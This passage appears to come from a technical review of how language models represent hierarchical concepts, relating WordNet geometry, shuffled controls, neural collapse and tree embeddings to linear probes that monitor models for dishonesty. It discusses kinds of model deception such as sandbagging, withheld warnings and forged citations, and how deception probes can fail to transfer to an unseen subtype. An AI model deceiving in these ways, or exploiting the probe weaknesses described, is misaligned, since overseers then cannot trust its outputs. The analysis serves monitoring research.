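Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet. For each category, they collected all the words beneath it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, and each output vector has 2,048 entries.

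To estimate a concept's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a group's members have similar scores. If m is the average of the concept's whitened word vectors and C_w their covariance matrix, the direction u and the vector v are

u = C_w⁺ m / |C_w⁺ m|  and  v = (u · m) u

The symbol ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the matrix has no ordinary inverse. The length of v is the average score of the concept's words along u. Because most concepts have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, Park and colleagues used a standard correction that stabilises the covariance estimate. The plain average m gave more scattered scores.

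They fitted each vector on 70% of a concept's words and scored the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for non-members. On average, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out scores dropped to about 0. The words in a real category therefore have something in common that extends to words not used in the fitting.

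The scores of zero are less convincing than the scores of one because the random words are mostly unrelated to the concept. The theory also requires related words outside the concept to score zero, such as "robin" on the mammal vector. The estimator uses only words that belong to the concept, so it does nothing to lower the scores of these related words. Testing a deception probe on unrelated chat, instead of on honest replies to questions that tempt the model to lie, has the same weakness.

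Another test added the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant versus animal, and measured the effect on pairs of words. The table gives the average change in log odds and its standard deviation across pairs.

| Vector added | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
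| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering increases the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13, which multiplies the odds by almost 170. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word barely change on average, as the theory predicts, but the effect varies between individual word pairs, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of more than three in either direction.

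This test also shows little about how the model behaves on real text. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two output vectors, so it doesn't depend on the text the model has read. Park and colleagues computed it from vectors they had fitted on all the words, including the test words.

To test orthogonality, they measured the cosine between each parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines were close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They did not test verbs in LLaMA-3-8B. With centred but unwhitened output vectors from Gemma-2B, the cosines were not close to 0, so the result depends on how the vectors are scaled.

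### The random-category objection

Almost any two vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. Finding that the vectors for a general and a specific concept are nearly orthogonal may therefore not be evidence of how the two concepts are related.

Critics of the first version of the paper reran its code on word lists with no suitable hierarchy. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Joy was orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Another set had categories of arbitrary words, with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" in the same category. These categories also looked orthogonal to their supposed parent, and they formed simplices just as the animal categories did.

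Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extend the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They replaced the trained output vectors with random ones and found the same orthogonality for the animal categories. They conclude that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Park replied that the emotion plot contained no information about the joy vector, because the critics had drawn the plot in the plane of the sadness and emotion vectors. Park also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites under the causal inner product, since some texts make both kinds of word more likely. This argument defends the theory, but it also means the causal inner product may not match the everyday idea of opposite concepts. Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added several.

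### What the shuffled controls show

One new baseline replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the baseline would give cosines far from 0 even for unrelated vectors. If the child's vector c and the random concept's vector r are unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71, because c − r includes −r. The baseline does show that children are related to their real parents, but this could be merely because they share words.

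A better control shuffled the output vectors among the words while keeping the categories nested. The shuffled "animal" category is a random set of words, and the shuffled "mammal" category is a subset of it. The cosines were still close to 0, so nesting alone is enough to produce orthogonality.

Park and colleagues explain why with an example. A child concept contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent contains these words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The six word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

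- The parent's squared length is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6.
- The product of the child and parent vectors comes from the three shared words, each of which contributes 1/3 × 1/6, so the total is also 1/6.

The two numbers are equal, so the child minus the parent is orthogonal to the parent, even though the categories mean nothing. The same calculation works for any number of words.

In the decisive control, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The shuffled categories now had cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to 0.

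The toy calculation accounts for the −0.2. If the parent's sample misses 30% of the child's words, the inner product of the two vectors falls by 30%, but the parent vector's length does not change. For a parent with two to three times as many words as the child, the cosine is then between −0.24 and −0.19. This drop does not occur in real categories because their words resemble one another, so "dog" scores about as high on the animal vector whether or not it was in the sample used to estimate that vector.

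The critics were right that the original test could not distinguish real categories from random ones, and that untrained vectors would pass it. But only the shuffled categories reached a cosine of −0.2, which is nine standard deviations from 0 for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The evidence still supports a finding about generalisation, because a vector fitted on some animal words gives mammals their full score, including mammals that were not in its sample.

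Sibling categories such as mammals and birds provide further evidence, because they share almost no words and so nesting cannot make their vectors similar. Park and colleagues found that siblings had similar vectors in Gemma-2B, and that the similarity disappeared after shuffling. This supports a shared animal component. It also suggests that bird words score above zero on the mammal vector, which contradicts the exact theory. The specific components in a real model apparently don't cancel the shared one exactly, unlike those of "dog" and "robin" in the invented example.

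This imperfection is harmless or even useful for a general monitor, because a probe for one kind of lie would also respond somewhat to related kinds. It is a drawback for a monitor that has to identify the kind of lie.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

A model can show this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives it from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear close together in text.

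Suppose that "flower" and "tree" fall under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with each word in the other branch. We can then measure how strongly the words vary along different splits by adding the similarities of words on the same side and subtracting those of words on opposite sides.

| Pattern | Calculation | Strength |
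|---|---|---|
| All four words together | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Plants against animals | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

The broad split between plants and animals is stronger than the narrow split between flowers and trees. Each split is an eigenvector of the table of similarities, and its strength is the corresponding eigenvalue. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, in effect keeps only the strongest eigenvectors, so its vectors separate plants from animals before they separate flowers from trees.

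Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for any regular tree in which similarity is positive and falls with distance. Their proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two branches below any point leaves all distances unchanged, so each pattern has either the same values on both branches or opposite values. Splits higher in the tree involve more words, and their leading patterns are at least as strong as those of lower splits.

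In English Wikipedia, co-occurrence within a 16-word window did fall with distance in WordNet. On the fitted curve, each extra step in the tree cuts the measure of co-occurrence to about 29% of its previous value. Nava and Wyart then sampled trees of 15 concepts, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words, and compared the predicted patterns with the real ones. The match was well above chance for word2vec-style vectors and for Gemma-2B's output vectors. It was also better than in a strict control that only shuffled the same 15 vectors' places in the tree.

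They also applied Park and colleagues' orthogonality test, with the 70% samples, to vectors built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The cosines were again close to 0. They weren't exactly 0, even though the curve contains no noise, and they varied more than Gemma-2B's. So a model can pass the test without any mechanism for keeping general and specific concepts apart. The hierarchy is still real, but it comes from the statistics of the text.

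The origin of this geometry matters for monitoring because co-occurrence reflects what a text is about. "Owl" and "bird" appear in the same articles. A lie about a drug trial uses much the same words as a true statement about it, so co-occurrence gives little reason to expect lies to form a separate branch. It gives more reason to expect a branch for texts about lying, and Apollo Research suspected that its probe was partly detecting such texts.

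### Middle layers and longer names

Whitening the output vectors works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the other layers open. Nava and Wyart checked the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by giving the models single names such as "Cat" or "Sea Turtle". The activations matched the predicted tree better than the shuffled controls did, but much less closely than the output vectors did.

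In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied middle layers in more detail. They used names that can span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They tested two Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Given "Osaka is part of", the model turns an activation for "Osaka" into one for "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximated this computation with a linear map, fitting a separate map for each level of each hierarchy. They then ran the map backwards from "Japan" to get a vector for things that are part of Japan. Because the map can also be run backwards from parents it was not fitted on, they could fit it on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test it on Asia and Africa.

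The table shows how often each method assigned an item to the right parent in Llama 3.1 8B. Sakata and colleagues used only items whose parents the model could already name in a multiple-choice test.

| Method | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 41% | 29% | 47% | 35% | 44% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 36% | 63% | 72% | 55% |
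| Linear map run backwards | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |

The linear classifier did worse than the map, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test items. Middle layers therefore contain hierarchical information that a linear method can extract, but the amount found depends heavily on the method. The vectors could also steer the model. Replacing one parent's vector with another's changed Llama 3.1 8B's preferred answer in 35 to 67% of cases, depending on the hierarchy. Steering worked much less well in the largest model, Qwen3 14B.

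Performance peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in an activation. The dimensions that mattered for steering differed between hierarchies. Vectors from one hierarchy often still identified parents in another, but steering with them mostly failed, and for some pairs of hierarchies it almost never worked. The identification result is the relevant one for a monitor, which needs to detect concepts but not steer with them.

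Individual errors show that the method's answers at different levels can contradict each other, because it doesn't force them to agree. It correctly classified "dolphin" as a cetacean, the group that includes whales, but then classified it as a fish. It also placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Separate probes for dishonesty and its subtypes could disagree in the same way. For example, a probe for forged citations could flag a response that the general dishonesty probe classifies as honest.

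Sakata and colleagues did not test orthogonality, because Park and colleagues' method doesn't apply to the middle layers. Their results support linear readability in those layers, which is a weaker property than orthogonality.

### From words to dishonest responses

The orthogonality theorem does not apply to dishonesty, because its proof requires every token to be either inside or outside a concept, and no set of words defines dishonesty. In Apollo Research's training data, a sentence about the blue whale is identical under the honest and the deceptive instruction, so each of its tokens would have to be both inside and outside the concept. A list of words such as "fraud" and "lie" would not solve this, because those words appear in honest confessions but not in competent lies.

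The theorem also describes how an activation affects the next token, whereas a monitor assesses a whole response. If a model deceives by withholding a warning, there may be no single token where the deception happens. Monitors also usually use activations from middle layers, where there is no established causal inner product. A researcher can whiten those activations, but no theorem connects the angles that result to the model's behaviour.

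The idea of equal scores does carry over, and it requires no choice of scale, because a given probe's scores don't depend on how one measures angles. After fitting a general probe, one can compute for each subtype

(subtype's average score − honest average) / (dishonest average − honest average)

using responses that were not in the training data. For a difference-of-means probe, a ratio of 1 for every subtype is the counterpart of Park and colleagues' orthogonality. Suppose that honest responses average 0 and dishonest ones 4. If white lies average 4.2 and withheld warnings 3.8, the ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, and one threshold may suit both. If they average 7 and 1, the ratios are 1.75 and 0.25, and a threshold set for white lies would miss most of the withheld warnings. The ratios always average 1 when weighted by the number of responses, so each subtype needs its own check.

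Claims about the angles between kinds of dishonesty need stricter controls. The table adapts those from the work on words.

| Control | How to apply it to dishonesty | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate examples | Fit the general and specific vectors on different responses | Right angles that come from using the same examples twice |
| Shuffled labels | Assign all responses to categories at random, keeping the sizes the same | Effects of high dimension and small samples |
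| Shuffled subtypes | Shuffle the subtype labels among dishonest responses only | A general resemblance among lies that has nothing to do with subtypes |
| Untrained model | Repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights | Patterns that don't depend on anything the model learned |
| Close negatives | Compare lies with honest replies to the same prompts | Vectors that only mark the topic or scenario |
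| Word statistics | Repeat the analysis with simple word vectors in place of activations | Structure that the wording alone explains |
| Change of scale | Measure the angles with and without whitening | Results that depend on one choice of inner product |

The cosine for real categories should be compared with the shuffled result rather than with 0. Under the assumptions of the toy calculation, fitting the parent and child on completely separate examples gives meaningless categories a cosine of −0.58 if the parent has twice as many examples as the child, and −0.5 if it has three times as many. Both are much further from 0 than the −0.2 in Park and colleagues' control, so separate samples make it easier to tell real structure from an artefact. Small samples also push the cosine for real categories below 0, because noise lengthens the parent vector without adding to what it shares with the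 child. A test with only a few dozen examples of each kind of lie could therefore miss a shared component.

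## Testing for simplex structure and predicting transfer to an unseen subtype

If the subtypes of a concept sit at the corners of a simplex, a linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest. This helps only with subtypes in the training data. Transfer to a new subtype depends on how large the component shared by all subtypes is compared with the components specific to each, and on where honest text sits in activation space. In the worst case, a probe trained on one kind of lie scores other kinds lower than honest text.

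### Park's condition for a simplex

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. None of its corners lies in the flat space through the others. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for a set of concepts form a simplex if the concepts exclude each other, as "mammal", "bird" and "fish" do, and the model can give them any combination of probabilities.

Suppose the three vectors lay on a single line. The step from mammal to bird would then be parallel to the step from bird to fish, so any movement along the line that changed the odds of fish against bird would also change the odds of bird against mammal. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely without changing the odds of bird against mammal. The same argument extends to larger sets, one corner at a time.

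Finding that concepts form a simplex is a fairly weak result, because the corners need not be equally far apart, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any handful of points forms a simplex, including the vectors for random categories. Kinds of dishonesty also aren't mutually exclusive, since a model can sandbag by omission. Testing whether related concepts are closer together than unrelated ones is more useful.

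### Neural collapse

Research on classifiers gives a more specific prediction. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. When a classifier is trained until its error is close to zero, all examples of a class converge on one point in its last layer, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Measured from their common centre, any two of the points for K classes have a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.07 for sixteen.

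Neural collapse erases hierarchy, so a model's representations of cars end up as far from its representations of trucks as from those of dogs. A fully collapsed model would likewise represent forged citations as no closer to white lies than to correct answers.

The prediction assumes that every training example has one correct label and that all labels are equally common. Language breaks the first assumption because many words can follow "San Francisco is famous for its". *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) therefore pairs each context with a set of possible next tokens, and finds that collapse to one point per token no longer minimises the training loss. Instead, contexts that share possible next tokens end up with similar activations.

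*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes the resulting geometry using a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word can follow the context and 0 if it can't, minus the column's average. If two of four words can follow a context, their entries are 0.5 and the other two are −0.5. The strongest patterns in this table become the main directions of the trained model's vectors. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. The model also learns stronger patterns earlier, which matches the coarse-to-fine order that Nava and Wyart derived from word co-occurrence.

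But long contexts are almost always unique. A given thousand-word passage probably occurs once in the training data, followed by one word, which recreates the conditions for collapse. Zhao and colleagues studied this conflict by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial languages.

The simplest language had 800 examples. Each combined a unique ID number with a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Although the labels don't encode the fact that red circles and red squares share a colour, the models had grouped the examples by colour and shape after 30 passes through the data. In some models, the correlation between the similarity of two examples' activations and the number of attributes the examples shared was close to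 1. By 10,000 passes, this structure had faded and the larger models had moved towards equal separation. A much simpler model, which only adds up word vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length, went through the same two stages.

A probe can transfer to an unseen subtype in the early geometry but not after full collapse. For example, a probe's direction might be the average for red circles minus the average for blue circles. In the early geometry, this probe also gives red squares a higher score than blue squares. After full collapse, it gives both the same score, because each is equally far from red circles and blue circles.

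It is unclear how close real language models come to collapse. Most train on their data about once, while the small transformers trained on theirs thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to real models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found that collapse increases with model size and training, and correlates with how well a model generalises, even among models of the same size. Larger models might therefore keep less of the structure that transfer requires, at least in the last layer. In the small transformers, collapse was generally strongest near the output, and groupings by meaning could survive in earlier layers, where monitors usually read activations.

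### Evidence from languages and shared concept geometry

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for simplices among languages, which form natural families. It studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used translated word pairs to compute a direction for each of the 28 language pairs.

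In all three models, the four languages of a family formed a rough tetrahedron. It was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, and similar languages were closer together. However, the evidence is plots, with no numerical measure of how regular the tetrahedra are. The right angle and the distances are more informative than the shape, since almost any four points form a tetrahedron.

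Marinov and colleagues also tested transfer by using the direction from Italian to Portuguese, fitted on words from those two languages, to score French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The direction partly separated the French passages from the Spanish ones, so a probe can pick up a distinction it was not trained on if the languages are related. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English might likewise work partly for Spanish and less well for more distant languages, but they did not test a filter.

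*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides evidence on a wider range of concepts. It compares 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models place the same items close together and the same items far apart. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, though it dropped modestly near the final layers.

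Hu and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with full collapse in the middle layers, although they did not test for simplices. If every concept were equally far from every other, two models could not share a pattern of which concepts are nearer and which are farther apart. The shared pattern also gives some reason to hope that distances between concepts measured in one model will be roughly right for another.

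A simplex can also appear for reasons unrelated to subtypes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for simplices whose corners represent possible states of affairs, with points between them representing uncertainty about which one holds. Groups of features can form a similar shape by covering different ranges of one variable. To rule that out, the paper tested whether a point's position predicted more than the best single feature did, and whether changing the position had the expected effect. Only one cluster of features passed both tests.

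### Separating any group of corners

Suppose 16 subtypes, some honest and some dishonest, sit at the ends of 16 perpendicular vectors of length 1. A linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest by using the sum of the group's vectors as its weights. Every member of the group then scores 1 and every other subtype scores 0. A linear probe can also separate any group of corners of any other simplex, even an irregular one, because a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant can take any chosen values at the corners.

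Because of this flexibility, a probe can separate white lies and correct answers from the other 14 subtypes just as easily as it can separate two kinds of lie. A probe's success at separating the dishonest corners from the honest ones is therefore no evidence that the dishonest corners have anything in common.

Broad groups are also harder to separate by a wide margin. A point in the hull of a group is a weighted average of its corners, and because the corners are perpendicular, the squared distance between points in two hulls is the sum of all the squared weights. Equal weights make this sum as small as possible. For a group of k corners out of n, the gap between the hulls is therefore

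gap = √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

The margin is half the gap. The last column of the table shows what happens if every member of the group also has a shared component of length 1, perpendicular to everything else.

| Corners in the group | Corners outside | Gap | Gap with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

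The gap between eight corners and the other eight is about half the gap between one corner and the rest. With 1,000 corners, the gap for an even split is only 0.06, though this is still much larger than the margins on a parabola. A shared component keeps the gap at 1 or more, however many subtypes there are. A monitor for a broad concept such as dishonesty therefore benefits from a shared component even when it has training examples of every subtype.

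### A toy model of transfer

A simple model makes it possible to calculate how well a probe detects a new subtype. Its numbers follow from its assumptions and are not measurements of any language model. Honest text is at the origin, and the average activation for dishonest subtype i is

xᵢ = a s + b uᵢ

Here s is the direction that all subtypes share, and uᵢ is the direction specific to subtype i. These directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The shared component has length a, and the specific component has length b. Examples, honest or dishonest, scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

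A difference-of-means probe trained on equal numbers of examples from m subtypes has the weights

w = a s + (b/m)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

Averaging keeps the whole shared component but divides each specific one by m. The average scores are then

- a² + b²/m for a subtype in the training data
- a² for an unseen subtype
- 0 for honest text

The noise in the scores has a standard deviation equal to the length of w, which is √(a² + b²/m). The AUROC is therefore

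AUROC = Φ( average score / (√2 × length of w) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two noisy scores, one honest and one dishonest.

The results below use a = 1 and b = 2, so the specific component is twice as long as the shared one.

| Subtypes in training | Average score, seen | Average score, unseen | AUROC, seen | AUROC, unseen |
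|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A probe trained on one subtype performs very well on new examples of that subtype but only slightly better than guessing on any other. The average score of an unseen subtype is always 1, however many subtypes are in the training data. Adding subtypes improves the AUROC on unseen ones by removing components specific to the seen subtypes, which contribute only noise when the probe scores an unseen one. This lowers the AUROC on the seen subtypes, because those components helped detect them.

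The best possible direction for unseen subtypes is s, with an AUROC of 0.76. More training data cannot raise this limit, which depends only on how a compares with the noise. With a = 1 and b = 2, reaching 0.75 takes about 40 training subtypes. Doubling b would quadruple this number.

The results are worse at the low false positive rates that a monitor needs. If the threshold flags 1% of honest text, the probe trained on one subtype catches 46% of new examples of that subtype and 3% of examples of an unseen subtype. Even a probe along s catches only 9%.

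Dishonesty has more than two levels, so some subtypes should share more than others. Suppose all kinds of fabrication share an additional component with a squared length of 2, and the squared length of the specific component falls from 4 to 2 to keep the total the same. A probe trained on white lies then has an AUROC of 0.94 on white lies, 0.83 on forged citations and 0.62 on withheld warnings. Adding more kinds of fabrication to the training set cannot raise the AUROC on withheld warnings above 0.66, because averaging over fabrications doesn't remove the additional component they share. Sixteen training subtypes from a single branch can therefore be less useful than four from different branches. Shi and colleagues found that existing benchmarks cover fabrication far more than omission, so it would be easy to build a training set with this fault.

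### When siblings point away from each other

The model so far assumes that the specific components are perpendicular. Suppose instead that there are three subtypes whose specific components point from the centre of a triangle to its corners, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. This is the arrangement that neural collapse produces for three classes. With a = 1 and b = 2 as before, a probe trained on the first subtype gives it an average score of 5. The other two have an average score of

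a² − b²/2 = 1 − 2 = −1

Honest text still averages 0, so the probe ranks the other two kinds of dishonesty below honest text, with an AUROC of 0.38. Natarajan and colleagues' probe on Gemma 2 9B also had an AUROC this low, though this could have other causes.

Adding a second subtype to the training data lowers the AUROC on the unseen third from 0.38 to 0.31. The specific components of the first two add up to the opposite of the third's, so the third's average score stays at −1 while the noise in the scores decreases. The specific components cancel only when the training data include all three subtypes, which leaves the shared direction and gives an AUROC of 0.76 on each. One plane can therefore cover all three subtypes, but a builder with examples of only two would not find it by training on them.

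The reversal happens because honest text is near the middle of the triangle, one unit from the centre, while each dishonest subtype is two units from the centre. Moving from honest text towards one subtype therefore means moving away from the others, much as moving from honest self-reports towards boasting means moving away from sandbagging.

With k equally spaced siblings, an unseen sibling's average score is a² − b²/(k − 1), so transfer is weakest when there are few siblings. For a = 1 and b = 2, the average is negative with three or four siblings, zero with five and 0.73 with sixteen.

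In Nava and Wyart's theory of word vectors, splits also push siblings in opposite directions, but the patterns siblings share outweigh this opposition because every pair of words in the tree has a positive similarity. Shared patterns may not outweigh the opposition between kinds of dishonesty, whose positions have to be compared with that of honest text.

### What the toy model leaves out

The most serious omission is sampling error, since the calculations assume that the builder knows each average exactly. With 100 honest and 100 dishonest examples and unit noise in all 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B's activations, the error in the difference of means would have a squared length of about 164, compared with 5 for the true difference when m = 1. The AUROC on the training subtype would fall from 0.94 to about 0.61. Noise in real activations is probably concentrated in far fewer directions,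 which would reduce the error.

Sampling error can also make subtypes appear to share a component. Under the model, a simple way to estimate a² is to subtract the honest average from each of two subtype averages and take the dot product of the differences. If both subtractions use the same 100 honest examples, the error in the honest average appears in both differences and adds about 82 to the estimate under the same assumptions, when the true value is 1. Using separate honest examples for each subtype avoids this.

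Real noise also varies across directions, and logistic regression gives less weight to the noisier ones. It would therefore transfer better than the model predicts if the specific components were noisier than the shared one, and worse if they were less noisy.

Subtypes don't stay at fixed points either. Hu and colleagues measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted when a prompt changed from a neutral mention of the word to, for example, the feelings it evokes. The most common direction of change accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation, so the shifts differed largely from word to word. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with rank correlations between concreteness and variety of −0.21 to −0.41. If kinds of dishonesty behave like abstract words, a and b would differ from one setting to another, and a probe could fail on a kind of lie it was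 trained on when the context is new.

Finally, honest text has several subtypes, including refusals, admissions of ignorance and honest answers to questions that can elicit lies, and each may have its own component. Some of these replies could contain part of s if this supposed shared component reflects the situation that elicits lies rather than the lie itself.

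## Testing for hyperbolic or tree-like distances

Some researchers argue that language models arrange hierarchies in hyperbolic space, a negatively curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance. The evidence for this curvature is weak, and flat space can also represent a tree exactly if it has enough dimensions, so a nested concept does not by itself rule out a linear probe. Even in hyperbolic space, a linear probe can draw the right boundaries if it reads suitable coordinates.

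### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path that joins them. A binary tree, where every node has two children, has 1,024 nodes at depth 10. If we draw this tree in a flat plane, with the root in the centre and each level one unit further out, the nodes at depth 10 share a circle with a circumference of about 63, which leaves about 0.06 units of circumference for each node. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r, which grows like e^r. At radius 10 the circumference is about 69,000, which leaves about 68 units for each node.

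Flat space cannot exactly reproduce the distances in a tree, even when the tree is just one node with three neighbours. Each neighbour is 1 from the central node and 2 from the other neighbours. In flat space, every pair of neighbours would have to lie directly opposite each other across the centre, which is impossible for three points. The best arrangement with the neighbours still 1 from the centre puts them 120 degrees apart, so they are only 1.73 from each other, and adding dimensions doesn't help.

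With the same angles in the hyperbolic plane, the distance d between two neighbours is given by

sinh(d/2) = sinh(ℓ) × sin 60°

where ℓ is the length of an edge. If ℓ = 1, d is 1.79 instead of 2, which is little better than flat space. If ℓ = 10, d is 19.7 instead of 20. The shortest route between two distant points bends towards the centre, much as a path through a tree has to go through the common parent.

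In 2011 Rik Sarkar used this fact to fit any tree into the hyperbolic plane. His method spaces the children of the root evenly around it, then moves each child to the centre in turn and places its own children the same way. With long enough edges, distances in the plane match distances in the tree to within any chosen percentage. But long edges make the coordinates very large. A tree ten levels deep with edges of length 10 needs hyperboloid coordinates (defined below) of around 10⁴³, more than a standard 32-bit number can store.

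Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that flat space, however many dimensions it has, distorts the distances in binary trees more and more as the trees get deeper. The distortion grows without limit, at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the depth. This lower bound grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.7 between 10 levels and 1,000, so the theorem gives little cause for concern about a tree of dishonesty concepts with four or five levels.

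### An exact tree in flat space

Bourgain's limit applies to ordinary distances. Squared distances in flat space can match a tree exactly. Give each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place each node at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. With "dishonesty" as the root, at zero, a tree with four leaves looks like this:

| Concept | Position |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | e₁ |
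| Omission | e₂ |
| White lies | e₁ + e₃ |
| Forged citations | e₁ + e₄ |
| Withheld warnings | e₂ + e₅ |
| Concealed abilities | e₂ + e₆ |

Subtracting the position of forged citations from that of white lies gives e₃ − e₄, which has a squared length of 2. Subtracting the position of withheld warnings instead gives e₁ + e₃ − e₂ − e₅, which has a squared length of 4. Both squared lengths equal the tree distances. The subtraction cancels the vectors for edges that the two paths share and leaves one vector for each edge between the two positions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the remaining vectors add up to the squared length of the difference.

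In this arrangement, the step from fabrication to white lies, e₃, is perpendicular to e₁, which is the hierarchical orthogonality that Park and colleagues tested for. The steps to different subtypes are also perpendicular to each other, which their theorem doesn't require.

The toy model of transfer is a tree of this kind too, with honest text at the root, one edge of length a that all subtypes share, and an edge of length b to each subtype. For any two subtypes, half of

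(squared distance from honest text to the first) + (squared distance from honest text to the second) − (squared distance between them)

is a², the squared length of the shared component. With a = 1 and b = 2, this is (5 + 5 − 8)/2 = 1. Tree-like distances therefore matter to a monitor mainly because they show how far the paths to different kinds of dishonesty run together before they separate.

The flat arrangement needs one dimension per edge, so a tree with 1,000 nodes takes 999 dimensions, while the hyperbolic plane needs two. This is a strong argument for hyperbolic space when vectors have to be short, but it is weak for Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries.

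### Probing for tree distances

Interest in hyperbolic representations grew after 2017, when Maximillian Nickel and Douwe Kiela introduced Poincaré embeddings, which place the items of a known hierarchy in hyperbolic space. On the mammal branch of WordNet, five dimensions were enough to give a word's true relatives an average rank of 1.26, where 1 is perfect. In *The Geometry of Meaning*, Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) reproduced the same branch without error in three-dimensional flat spacetime, the geometry of special relativity. They identified a word's ancestors by which points could have influenced it, instead of by distance alone. Both methods fit coordinates to a hierarchy supplied in advance, so their results are evidence about what a space can represent, not about how language models use it.

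In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested BERT, an early Google language model, with a structural probe. The probe is a linear map fitted so that the squared distance between two words' mapped activations matches the number of edges between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. It recovered much of the grammar from BERT's activations. Emily Reif and colleagues then pointed out that representing the tree's edges as perpendicular vectors would explain why squared distances are the natural choice.

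Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for tree structure in a model's reasoning. They described binary trees with at most seven nodes, numbered at random, and asked models for the shortest path between nodes. They then reduced the activations for the nodes in each answer to their ten main directions and fitted two probes. The depth probe is a single direction along which a node's score matches its depth. The distance probe is a projection into two to five dimensions, where the distances between nodes match their distances in the tree.

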